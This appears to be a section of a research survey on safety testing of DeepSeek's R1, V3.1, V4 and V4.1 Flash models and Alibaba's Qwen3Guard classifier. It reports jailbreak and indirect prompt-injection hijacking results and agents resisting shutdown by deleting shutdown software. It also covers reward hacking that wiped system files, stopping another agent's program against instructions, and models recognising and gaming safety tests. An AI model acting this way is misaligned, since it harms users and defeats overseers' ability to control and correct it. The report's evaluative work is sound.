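In one example, a user asked how to break into the United Nations' networks. R1's reasoning, which the user could read, went through possible ways in before noting that this was illegal, and R1 then refused. In milder cases, R1 identified the risk early and used its reasoning to work out a safer response, mentioning only general information. The safety gap between the reasoning and the final answer is small on AirBench and largest for jailbreaks, where R1 more often produced the harmful material before declining.

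The study also examines how useful a harmful answer would be, a question that DeepSeek's safety report left out. In 200 simulated conversations, the tested model was told to trick another model, which played the victim, into revealing information or running malware. R1 and V3 attempted the deception in every conversation, and o3-mini in 5%. A grading model scored the attempts from 0 to 5 for persuasion, rapport and argument. R1 averaged 2.89 and V3 2.17. Two models that rate helpfulness also rated R1's answers as more helpful than V3's on the AirBench requests that both had answered unsafely. The scores show that R1 was more skilful than V3, but they don't show how many people it would fool, because the graders and the victim were all language models.

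Zhou and colleagues also tested the largest distilled model, which DeepSeek's safety report left out, and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.3, from which DeepSeek made it. The distilled model was less safe in all four tests without jailbreaks. On AirBench, 46.0% of its answers were safe, compared with 52.9% of Llama's. For misuse of code execution, the shares were 43.2% and 70.4%. DeepSeek's fine-tuning had apparently weakened some of Meta's safety training, although the distilled model did slightly better than Llama against jailbreaks.

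The models refused few harmless requests. R1 fully or partly refused 4% of them, V3 2% and OpenAI's o3-mini 7.2%. o3-mini was much safer, yet it needlessly refused only modestly more requests. DeepSeek could have trained R1 to refuse a good deal more before it became as cautious as o3-mini.

### From R1 to V3.1 on the same tests

None of these studies covers the later releases. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, ran more than 1,600 probes against R1-0528, DeepSeek's May 2025 update. *DeepSeek R1 (May 28th Update) Security Report* gives pass rates of 39% for trust and safety and 29% for legal compliance. The model failed about six in ten probes overall. Without results from the same probes on the January version, those rates can't show whether the update helped.

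The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body within the US standards institute NIST, tested R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 on the same tasks as four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4. According to TechRepublic, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using the companies' APIs. The DeepSeek results therefore reflect the refusals trained into the models, without the company's risk control system.

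NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the official summary of 30 September 2025, describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, it still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents built on American frontier models. In simulated environments, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details.

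The summary gives exact security figures only for R1-0528. Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* reports figures for V3.1 from the full evaluation. Attackers hijacked V3.1 agents into sending phishing emails in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-5, and V3.1 complied with nearly 100% of malicious requests. In hijacking tests reported by TechRepublic, the original R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes 37% of the time, compared with 4% for American models.

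| Model | Malicious requests answered under a jailbreak | Agent hijacking |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (January 2025) | At least 94%, judging from NIST's ranking | Tried to send out login codes in 37% of tests |
| R1-0528 (May 2025) | 94% | On average 12 times the rate of US frontier models |
| V3.1 (August 2025) | Nearly 100% | Sent phishing emails in 48% of cases |
| US reference models | 8% | 4% for login codes; 0% for phishing emails (GPT-5) |

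The hijacking column mixes different tasks, so R1's 37% and V3.1's 48% don't by themselves show a decline in security. NIST's ranking is more useful for this comparison. If R1-0528 was the most secure of the three, V3.1 was less secure overall, even though DeepSeek released it three months later and it was the most capable of the three in CAISI's other tests. R1-0528 was the most successful update for safety, but it can have improved on R1 by at most six percentage points under this jailbreak, because R1 can't have answered more than 100% of requests.

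By this measure, seven months of public criticism had almost no visible effect on the downloadable weights. DeepSeek may have improved its hosted filter during those months, but CAISI's method wouldn't have detected that. It also wouldn't have shown any gain against weaker jailbreaks, because the three models are hard to distinguish with a technique that succeeds 94% of the time.

The hijacking results have no such ceiling and matter more as people connect models to email and files. In a note on hijacking, CAISI calls the attack "indirect prompt injection". In the earlier study by Zhou and colleagues, indirect injections succeeded 61% of the time against R1, 62% against V3 and 44% against o3-mini, a far smaller gap than CAISI's twelvefold one. American developers may have made faster progress against these attacks during 2025, or CAISI's tasks may have suited their models better. A twelvefold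 gap would also be much less serious if the rates were 12% and 1% than if they were 60% and 5%.

### A government test of "adversary AI"

In CAISI's press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (South China Morning Post, 2025) also highlighted the phrase. CAISI therefore did not present its work as a neutral comparison. It also had a reason to choose comparisons that favoured American companies, because President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered the evaluations and the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, promotes American AI abroad.

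NIST announced that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Cybernews notes that this figure comes from comparing V3.1 with a single, relatively small model, GPT-5-mini. It also quotes the NIST report's disclaimer that the results are preliminary and limited to specific domains.

The jailbreak comparison may also have favored the American models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 have no public weights, so CAISI must have accessed them through a service, where their developers may run filters. It ran DeepSeek's models without such a service. DeepSeek had complained in *Nature* about comparisons of this kind. The fairest American counterpart is gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, but the public summary gives only a combined figure for the reference models. The comparison is still the right one for someone deciding whether to download V3.1.

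What counts as unsafe also depends on the tester's country. CAISI asked the models 190 questions on Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and counted censored or misleading replies against them. Ying and colleagues used a standard whose first category is the violation of core socialist values, including subversion of the regime. A frank answer about 1989 would help a model in the American test and could well count against it in the Chinese one. Questions about malware and fraud don't have this problem, so they are better for comparing results between countries.

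The political framing doesn't seem to explain the jailbreak result. DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% for the unfiltered R1 is close to CAISI's 94% for R1's successor, and DeepSeek had no reason to make its model look bad. CAISI has also found differences between Chinese models. It later described GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, as potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

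A model's willingness to help attackers matters less if it isn't very good at hacking. TechRepublic reports that V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 solved 74%. In 2025, DeepSeek's models were much more willing than the best American models to help with cyberattacks, but less able to. Their willingness would matter more if DeepSeek closed the gap in ability without making its models refuse more of these requests.

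### V3.2 and the tests DeepSeek didn't publish

The model cards for these releases were little help in judging risk. The European Open Source AI Index found nothing on biases, risks or limitations in the card for V3's base model. The cards for R1-0528 and V3.1 appear to have had the same gap and to have focused on reasoning, coding and tool use. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, ten weeks after its *Nature* paper, the card again contained no safety evaluations.

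In Transformer, Shakeel Hashim wrote that if DeepSeek had skipped testing, the decision was extremely irresponsible. He didn't think V3.2 was capable enough to be dangerous, and he acknowledged that there were few concrete examples of serious harm from DeepSeek's models. He was concerned because a developer has to recognise the first dangerous model before publishing its weights. He gave the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that had already been released when people discovered it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate.

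Hashim also argued that silence about testing makes it harder to believe that China takes AI safety seriously, gives American companies an excuse to cut corners, and gives the US government another argument for restricting chip exports. This holds even if DeepSeek did run tests, because foreign governments can't take into account tests they don't know about.

There is some evidence that DeepSeek had run tests of this kind. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao recount a South China Morning Post report that DeepSeek had quietly completed an evaluation of its models for frontier risks. The report cited unnamed sources, the scope and date of the evaluation are unknown, and DeepSeek didn't respond to requests for comment. The account describes R1-0528 and the March 2025 version of V3 as DeepSeek's latest models, so it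 seems to predate V3.2 and probably doesn't answer Hashim's criticism.

This weakens the claim that DeepSeek ignored frontier risk altogether. But outsiders can't tell whether it tested the model weights alone or the hosted service, what result would have made it hold back a release, or whether anyone independent checked the work. The evaluation may have found a serious problem, or may have been too easy to reveal one.

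Sarah Sun, director of the non-profit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, attributes the secrecy to incentives. She argues that American companies publish risk assessments partly because doing so helps them raise money, whereas a Chinese company that admits to a risk may have trouble with regulators and investors. Her argument explains secrecy about frontier risks better than secrecy about ordinary misuse, since DeepSeek had already published very poor jailbreak results for R1 in *Nature*.

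DeepSeek later wrote a more formal model card for V3.2, apparently in April 2026, judging by the file name. In it, DeepSeek lists intended uses such as question answering and general agent tasks, and separates use through the API from use of the downloaded weights. Under "Acceptable Use Policy", DeepSeek refers API customers to the platform's terms of service, and people who download the weights only to the MIT licence, which does not forbid any harmful use.

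## DeepSeek V4 and the evaluations of 2026

DeepSeek again published little about safety when it released V4. Two outside organisations in Beijing, Concordia AI and Fangcun AI, provided some of the missing information by testing models from the V4 family for dangerous behaviour. DeepSeek paid for Concordia's evaluation. Both organisations found that newer versions behaved better than older ones and that the models sometimes resisted shutdown.

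### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in a Pro version with 1.6 trillion parameters and a Flash version with 284 billion. DeepSeek's technical report on both, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists no safety section in its table of contents, and its headings for tests of the finished model cover standard benchmarks, Chinese writing, search, office work and coding. Transformer had complained about much the same omission for V3.2 less than five months earlier.

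A company can do safety training without giving it a heading in its report, so the account of post-training is a better place to look. This account differs a good deal from the one for R1. DeepSeek first trained a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then combined more than ten specialists into one model by "on-policy distillation", in which a student model generates answers and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of a teacher, here one of the specialists.

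Training reduces a weighted sum over the teachers:

loss = w₁ × D(student, teacher 1) + w₂ × D(student, teacher 2) + …

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the student's probability for every possible next token matches the teacher's, and it grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. DeepSeek says only that the weights, w, typically reflect each specialist's relative importance.

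Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two teachers. A safety specialist refuses the phishing request 90% of the time, while a coding specialist refuses it 10% of the time and otherwise builds the page. With equal weights, the loss is lowest when the student refuses half the time. If the coding specialist has three times the weight, that falls to 25%. DeepSeek intends the student to learn from the specialist relevant to the task, so in practice the refusal rate would depend largely on whether the training treats the request as a safety matter or a web design job.

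DeepSeek doesn't name a safety specialist, but V4 Pro almost certainly had some refusal training. In May, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), written for the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that the model refused every plain harmful request, but that a publicly known bypass for V3.2 still worked on it. The refusals may have come from a safety specialist among the ten or more that DeepSeek trained, or from the work on instruction following.

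DeepSeek also stopped using the kind of reward model that had scored R1's answers for safety. For V4 tasks that a program can't check, it wrote rubrics (lists of criteria) and had the model in training grade answers against them. Reinforcement learning improved the model's grading as well as its answers. DeepSeek's description of the method doesn't mention harm, though a rubric could easily include "does not help with fraud". A model that grades itself may also repeat its mistakes. If the story about a fraud course for bank staff gets it to help with fraud, the same story may get it to approve that answer when grading.

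DeepSeek released the full version of V4 Pro on 13 August, apparently without a new technical report. NVIDIA (2026), which offers the August weights on its platform, refers users to the V4 report. That report describes the preview, so it does not explain the safety gains that Concordia later found in the August version.

### V4.1 Flash

V4.1 Flash followed on 10 September. In its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek writes that post-training used no new algorithms and that all substantive changes were in the data. DeepSeek used software to create tasks and practice environments for agents on a large scale, then ran more reinforcement learning on them. The report's table of contents again lists no section on safety. In the release note, DeepSeek (2026) advertises speed, cost and benchmark results and doesn't mention safety. New weights came out on 17 October, and vLLM's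 guide to running them, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, still relies on the technical report for its recommended settings.

One part of the V4.1 report bears on safety. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*, Jonathan Kemper of The Decoder found that DeepSeek describes reward hacking during training. Agents occasionally exploited newly published software vulnerabilities or wiped important system files in their test environments. This is a candid admission. A month later, Fangcun looked for the same kind of behaviour, in which an agent completes its task by doing something it shouldn't.

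DeepSeek says in its public document on training methods that it carries out safety evaluations and red-teaming and develops internal systems for managing risk. Such statements did not count in the SemiAnalysis survey of Chinese releases, which, Arab48 reports, required a number or a substantive finding about a particular model. Of the 31 releases that met this standard, only nine had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis stressed that a lack of published results doesn't prove that a model wasn't tested.

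Missing results matter more for these models than they did for V3.2, which Transformer thought probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. DeepSeek put V4 Pro's reasoning about three to six months behind the best closed models. It later reported that V4.1 Flash scored 88.1 on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, ahead of every rival with a listed score. The Next Web had not verified DeepSeek's figures, and there is some reason for caution because CAISI found that V4 did worse on several tests DeepSeek had left out of its report, including a cybersecurity benchmark, than DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested. Even so, the figures suggest improvement, since V3.1 had trailed GPT-5 badly at hacking exercises only a year before.

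### Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro

Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, published its evaluation of V4 Pro in late November 2026. DeepSeek paid for it and promised not to change or block the findings, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed by Metro Libre.

The evaluation covered five areas of risk. dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* mentions cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, which make five if biological and chemical threats are counted separately. Concordia counted them separately in its earlier monitoring of models from 15 developers, described in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. DeepSeek had not tested for most of these risks in its safety report on R1 in *Nature*.

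Concordia found that the August version of V4 Pro was substantially safer than the April version. It also found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive its developers, but resisted attempts to shut it down in some cases. These findings are compatible because a model needs many steps to copy itself to another computer, but may need only one command to stop a shutdown program.

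In a typical shutdown test, the tester gives an agent a long job on an isolated computer, such as sorting several hundred files, and lets it run commands. Partway through, the agent reads a notice that a program is about to shut it down. The agent may keep working until the program stops it, or it may find the program and delete it. The tester checks the computer's records to see which happened. Because the same model can act differently each time, the tester repeats the test many times and reports the share of runs in which the agent interfered with the shutdown.

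The agent's instructions strongly affect that share. If the operator has told it only to finish the job, the agent can treat the shutdown as an obstacle. The simplest safeguard is a line in the instructions telling it to allow the shutdown even if the job is unfinished. Other safeguards work outside the model, such as running the shutdown program from an account that the agent can't access. "Resistance in some cases" is therefore hard to interpret without both the rate and the instructions.

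Concordia also warned that malicious users with enough technical skill can bypass the safeguards behind the improvement. The gains from April to August therefore apply only to the August weights as released, not to modified copies or the April weights.

By the time the evaluation appeared, DeepSeek had announced that from 14 September its API would send all V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash until a V4.1 Pro was ready. R1's safety results had come out similarly late. Concordia's findings are now most useful to people who run V4 Pro themselves or rent it from another company, without DeepSeek's hosted filter.

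DeepSeek's payment is a reason for some caution, since a consultancy that depends on AI developers for work has an interest in pleasing them. The promise not to block the findings addresses the most obvious risk, that a customer suppresses a bad result. Concordia did publish an embarrassing result, which suggests that the promise had some value. Cheng Yuan, who leads Concordia's work on AI safety and governance, argues that independent testers make evaluation results easier to trust.

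But the promise covers only what happens to the findings. It doesn't commit DeepSeek to delay a release if a test goes badly, or to pay for another test. The evaluation came out more than three months after the August weights, too late to help anyone decide whether to download them at launch.

### Fangcun AI's test of V4.1 Flash

Fangcun AI independently ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash to test whether an agent built on the model would go beyond its instructions, evade human oversight or improperly influence people. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters report, describes Fangcun as a group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. Fangcun said that DeepSeek gave it no funding, free computing or special access, and that it used the public API.

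| | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4 Pro, April and August versions | V4.1 Flash, October version |
| DeepSeek's part | Paid, and promised not to change or block the findings | None |
| Scope | Five areas of severe risk | 34 evaluations of agent behaviour |
| Improvement | August version over April version | October version over earlier V4 models in several tests |
| Shutdown | Resisted in some cases | Disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs after a warning, and in 2% when told to allow shutdown |

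The two shutdown results don't form a trend. V4.1 Flash has a new architecture and about a third of V4 Pro's parameters, so it is a different model, not an update of the one Concordia tested. Each group also designed its own tests, so a lower rate from one group could reflect an easier scenario as much as a safer model.

The gap between 39% and 2% in Fangcun's own test is very unlikely to be chance, because a rate that rounds to 2% requires at least about 40 runs, unless Fangcun averaged several tests. The model could evidently leave the shutdown software alone and nearly always did when told to, but when it only knew that a shutdown was coming, it often put the job first. Fangcun's researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". This looks more like excessive persistence than a wish to survive, although the practical problem for the computer's owner is the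 same.

It also means much of the problem is easy to fix, because anyone who builds an agent on V4.1 Flash can add the instruction, including people who run the downloaded weights. But they have to know they need it, and a 2% failure rate is still high for an agent that runs thousands of times a day. According to Fangcun, V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week after the October release.

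Another test produced a similar result without any threat of shutdown. During a long task, the model stopped a program belonging to another AI agent to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere with that program. Fangcun also found that the model could exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, told Global Times that in reinforcement learning, a model can discover strategies its developers didn't anticipate. He said that people generally regard such a strategy as an improvement in capability in an environment with clearly defined rules, but that in real use it may cross boundaries humans have set. His explanation fits the reward hacking in DeepSeek's own report, and DeepSeek says it used larger-scale reinforcement learning for V4.1 Flash. It also fits the memory example, in which the model put its task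 ahead of an explicit instruction.

Fangcun also reported that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios involving blackmail and access to potentially dangerous tools, and when explicitly told to allow shutdown. Global Times reports that the model approached or matched leading closed models in several areas.

Fangcun tested through DeepSeek's API between 4 and 25 October. By then, according to DeepSeek's release note, requests for V4 Pro or V4 Flash went to V4.1 Flash. Unless Fangcun got its results for the earlier V4 models before then or from another host, it was comparing V4.1 Flash with itself. The October version came out on the 17th, which left at most nine days to test it.

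Fangcun develops safety products and has worked with Tencent, one of DeepSeek's competitors. Dong concludes that training alone can't keep agents safe and that they need outside monitoring while they run. This conclusion would help sell such products, but it also follows fairly directly from the 39% figure. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, says the aim was to draw attention to problems common to large models, not to single out DeepSeek.

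Most of these evaluations test what an agent does on its own initiative. They provide little evidence about whether V4.1 Flash would build a phishing page for someone who asked for one. The outside tests in 2025 mainly examined how models respond to such requests.

### How evaluation awareness weakens the results

Fangcun warned that V4.1 Flash often appeared to recognise that it was in a test, so its behaviour in the test may not fully reflect its behaviour in normal use. The same problem probably affects Concordia's results. According to dnoticias.pt, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai published a study in November in which several leading Chinese and Western models, including some from DeepSeek and Meta, could recognise safety tests.

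Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, had found early signs of this in June. It used a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where something threatens its goals or continued operation. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 60%, meaning that it recognised the test and adjusted its answers in most cases. V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional, according to South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*. The newspaper also reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

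Recognising a test does no harm to the result if the model then behaves as it would anyway. The difficulty arises when it behaves differently, because the measured rate is then a mixture:

measured rate = r × (rate when the model recognises the test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Here r is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test. Suppose, as an invented example, that V4.1 Flash recognised Fangcun's warning test in 60% of runs, behaved better because of it, and disabled the shutdown software in only 20% of those runs. It must then have disabled the software in about 68% of the other runs to reach 39% overall. The overall rate could also be higher than the rate in unrecognised runs, because a model that thinks it is in a story may act like the rebellious machine the story seems to call for. If V4.1 Flash disabled the software in 55% of the runs in which it recognised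 the test, the rate in the others would be 15%.

The 2% result is more robust. With the same 60% recognition rate, even if every failure came from runs in which the model didn't recognise the test, the failure rate in those runs would be 5%. Recognition would have to be much higher to hide a serious problem. If the model recognised the test in 90% of runs, the failure rate in the rest could be as high as 20%.

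Apparent improvements between versions may partly reflect the newer model recognising more tests. For example, two versions might both resist shutdown in 50% of runs when they don't recognise the test and in 10% when they do. If the older version recognises 10% of tests and the newer one 60%, the measured rate falls from 46% to 26%, although both would behave the same in real use. Concordia's gains from April to August, and Fangcun's from earlier V4 models to V4.1 Flash, could each include some of this effect. It probably doesn't account for all of the progress, since training a model to accept shutdown should have some success, but the published results don't separate the effect of training from that of test recognition.

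Testers can at least sort the runs by whether the model's written reasoning mentions a test, and compare the rates, though a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. With open weights, researchers can also examine what happens inside the model as it answers. Li similarly says that open-weight models give outsiders more to examine than closed ones. Fangcun used the API, which doesn't give access to the model's internals.

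### Outside testing and the government's warnings

Other Chinese developers have brought in outside testers. Metro Libre reports that Tencent had Fangcun and Alice, an Israeli-American start-up, review the risks of its Hy4 model. In September, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, worked with Concordia on the risks of its open-weight GLM models. Companies that signed the December 2024 commitments agreed to red-team their models but did not have to use an outside assessor or publish the results, so DeepSeek went beyond its pledge when it paid Concordia and agreed not to interfere. However, Fangcun and Concordia do most of this work, and two small organisations with overlapping customers are a narrow base for an independent testing industry.

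During the same months, Chinese officials warned about losing control of AI. Arab48 describes a new version of the national AI safety governance framework, dated 14 September, from the cybersecurity standards committee that the Cyberspace Administration oversees. The committee warns that models may obtain permissions or outside resources without authorisation, get round safeguards, deceive evaluators and hide their abilities. In early November, according to dnoticias.pt, the government went further and warned that the most advanced models showed signs of escaping human control, which could threaten humanity's survival.

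Z.ai's work with Concordia and Fangcun's test of V4.1 Flash both came before the November warning, so the warning can't have started the move to outside testing, but it may make such tests easier to publish. Sarah Sun had argued that a Chinese company that admits to a risk may get into trouble with regulators and investors. Now that the government has described resistance to shutdown as a problem common to advanced models, a company takes less political risk by disclosing it in its own model. Disclosing a poor result on phishing or malware is still risky, because it reflects more directly on the company's own safety training.

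US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that China and the United States would share their methods for evaluating advanced models. Neither country mentioned talks about this in its statement afterwards. Common methods would be useful because CAISI, Concordia and Fangcun have all tested DeepSeek's models in 2026, but nobody can yet put their results on one scale.

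## Alibaba's Qwen reports and the Qwen3Guard safety model

Alibaba has published far more about filtering a model's output than about training its main Qwen models to refuse harmful requests. Its technical reports on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 mention safety only briefly. In September 2025 it released Qwen3Guard, a family of guard models that anyone can run alongside a language model. The Qwen3Guard report also describes how Alibaba retrained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to respond more safely. Qwen3-4B's scores before the retraining are probably the best evidence Alibaba has published of how an ordinary Qwen3 model handles harmful requests.

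### Safety in the Qwen2.5 report

The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2024) describes three main stages of post-training and lists harmlessness as a goal only for the last.

In the first stage, Alibaba fine-tuned the models on more than a million examples. It describes examples of long answers, mathematics, coding, following instructions, tables, logic and less common languages, but does not mention harmful requests. The description focuses on improvements over Qwen2, so Alibaba may have kept older safety examples without mentioning them. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) lists safety among the skills in a fine-tuning set of more than 500,000 examples. In the second stage, Alibaba used direct preference optimisation on about 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers, again in mathematics, coding, following instructions and logic.

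The last stage was reinforcement learning with a reward model. People and software chose the better answer in each training pair using six criteria: truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and freedom from bias. Under the harmlessness criterion, an answer should avoid anything that could lead to illegal, immoral or harmful behaviour.

Alibaba used one reward model for all six criteria, whereas DeepSeek trained a separate one for safety in R1. A single score has to combine criteria that can conflict. For a phishing request, a working page is relevant and does what the user asked, while a refusal is harmless and concise. Which response scores higher depends on how the labellers weighed the criteria. The Qwen Team doesn't report those weights, the number of harmful requests in the training set, or the reward model's error rate on those requests.

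The order in which Alibaba trained on requests could have helped safety. Alibaba sampled eight answers to each request and trained first on the requests whose answers had the most varied scores. If the reward model penalised phishing pages, a request for one that Qwen2.5 sometimes refused and sometimes answered would have come early in training.

The public benchmarks that Alibaba lists for the finished models cover knowledge, mathematics, coding, following instructions and human preference. None measures refusals, jailbreaks or frontier risk. DeepSeek later found that the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on public safety benchmarks. The omission therefore doesn't mean that Qwen2.5 was unsafe, but Alibaba's account isn't enough to explain that score.

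### Safety in the Qwen3 report

Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) contains even less about safety in post-training. The largest models went through four stages:

1. Alibaba fine-tuned them on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and science.
2. It applied reinforcement learning to 3,995 problems with checkable answers.
3. It fine-tuned them on a mixture of answers with and without written-out reasoning, so that users could switch the reasoning ("thinking") on or off.
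4. It applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of task.

Alibaba doesn't list harmlessness among its five goals for the fourth stage, though this would be the natural place for safety training, as it was in R1. The goals are following instructions, using the right format, matching human preferences, working as an agent, and handling specialised tasks such as answering from retrieved documents. Alibaba had named harmlessness as a criterion for Qwen2.5. One of the three kinds of reward comes from a model trained on human preferences, and people may well have preferred refusals to phishing pages, but the Qwen Team says this reward improves engagement and helpfulness and doesn't mention harm.

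The benchmark list for the finished models has an "alignment tasks" group, which covers following instructions, general human preference and writing. The term often includes safety, but the list has no tests of harmful requests, jailbreaks, agent hijacking or needless refusals.

Alibaba reports that it labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of pre-training text by educational value, field, domain and safety, and used the labels to filter and mix the data. It doesn't say what counted as unsafe or how much it removed, so the filter could have targeted weapons chemistry, pornography or political content. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gave no points for this disclosure because Alibaba doesn't describe its specific methods. The report is part of an assessment that gave Alibaba 26 points out of 100, including three for the first 16 indicators, which all concern training data.

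Most of the smaller Qwen3 models, including Qwen3-4B, skipped the four stages. Alibaba trained them to imitate the answers and next-token probabilities of a larger Qwen3 model. They could learn to refuse the phishing request only if the larger model refused it and the training prompts included similar requests. Alibaba doesn't say whether the prompts included any.

### What Qwen3Guard classifies

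Qwen3Guard works outside the language model, much like DeepSeek's risk control system, but people can download it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes two versions, one that judges a whole text and one that judges each token as the language model produces it. Both come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters and are available under the Apache 2.0 licence.

The guard model puts each prompt or answer into one of three classes:

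- **Safe** covers content that is harmless in most situations.
- **Controversial** covers content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on the operator's rules.
- **Unsafe** covers content that is harmful in most situations.

The operator decides whether the middle category counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). A children's tutoring service might choose strict mode, and a publisher of crime fiction might choose loose mode.

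Qwen3Guard also labels the type of harm. Eight types apply to both prompts and answers, including violence, non-violent crime, self-harm, personal data, copyright and "politically sensitive topics". A ninth, for prompts only, covers jailbreaks. The phishing page would come under non-violent crime, which includes hacking. Biological and chemical weapons have no type of their own, though instructions for making weapons count as violence. Alibaba defines the political type as deliberately false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. This definition is narrower than the Chinese rules on political content, but the training examples determine what the guard model flags in practice.

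### How Alibaba labelled the training data

Alibaba trained the version that classifies whole texts using more than 1.19 million labelled prompts and answers. Language models wrote many of the prompts from examples and keywords for each type of harm. Alibaba paired some harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard model wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

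Harmful answers were harder to collect because post-trained models rarely write them. Alibaba got them from base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which have no refusal training. It also collected written-out reasoning from R1, Qwen3 and other reasoning models.

Several Qwen models then voted on the label for each example. Alibaba checked the votes against a small set that people had labelled and reports an F1 score above 0.9. F1 combines two rates:

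F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the classifier flags. If a guard model flags 100 texts, 90 of them correctly, and misses another 30 unsafe ones, its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is about 0.82.

The voting made it possible to label a very large dataset, but it also means Qwen3Guard learned mostly from other Qwen models' labels. If those models are too lenient about some kind of fraud, Qwen3Guard is likely to be too.

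Few examples were clearly controversial, so Alibaba found more by using disagreement between models. It split the data into two halves and trained two classifiers on the first half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, which made one stricter than the other. Both classifiers then labelled the second half, and Alibaba marked an example as controversial when their labels differed. It then swapped the halves and repeated the process. Alibaba contradicts itself about which mixture produces the stricter classifier, but the method works either way because it needs only the disagreement. Finally, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, helped correct labelling errors, which improved average F1 by about 0.5 to 1 point.

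### How well it classifies

The table gives average F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter version that classifies whole texts. Alibaba's published averages use whichever mode scored higher on each benchmark. The strict column instead averages the scores Alibaba published for strict mode alone.

| Test set | Better mode each time | Strict mode only | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
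| English answers | 83.9 | 83.6 | 79.9 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 81.5 | 68.4 |
| Chinese answers | 87.1 | 85.9 | 63.0 |
| Prompts in 40 languages | 85.0 | 85.0 | 80.9 |
| Answers in 17 languages | 77.6 | 77.2 | 74.0 |

Qwen3Guard's ranking on English prompts depends on the choice of mode. With strict mode throughout, it scores slightly below PolyGuard, a rival built on a Qwen model. Its loose-mode score of 86.3 is also below PolyGuard's. Alibaba has a reasonable argument for switching modes, because the benchmarks disagree about what is unsafe and an operator could choose the mode that fits its own rules. But the rivals had no such choice, and Alibaba picked the better mode after seeing the scores.

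Qwen3Guard is ahead in either mode at classifying answers. Classifying answers matters more for preventing harm than classifying prompts, because the answer is what reaches the user of a hosted service. The smallest version also did well, scoring 82.0 on English answers, so a company could add a useful filter without much computing power.

Qwen3Guard's lead on Chinese prompts comes partly from one of the three benchmarks, an in-house test of political content on which it scored 88.6 and PolyGuard 48.3. Without that test, the lead shrinks from about 17 points to five. The foreign guard models probably had little training on Chinese political rules, so this result is weak evidence of how well Qwen3Guard detects phishing or malware compared with them.

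Alibaba says Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. Almost half of the training data is in Chinese or English, and Alibaba machine-translated examples into 15 more languages. The prompt tests cover 40 languages, so users of the others must rely on the underlying Qwen3 model's language skills carrying over to safety classification.

### Judging an answer as the model writes it

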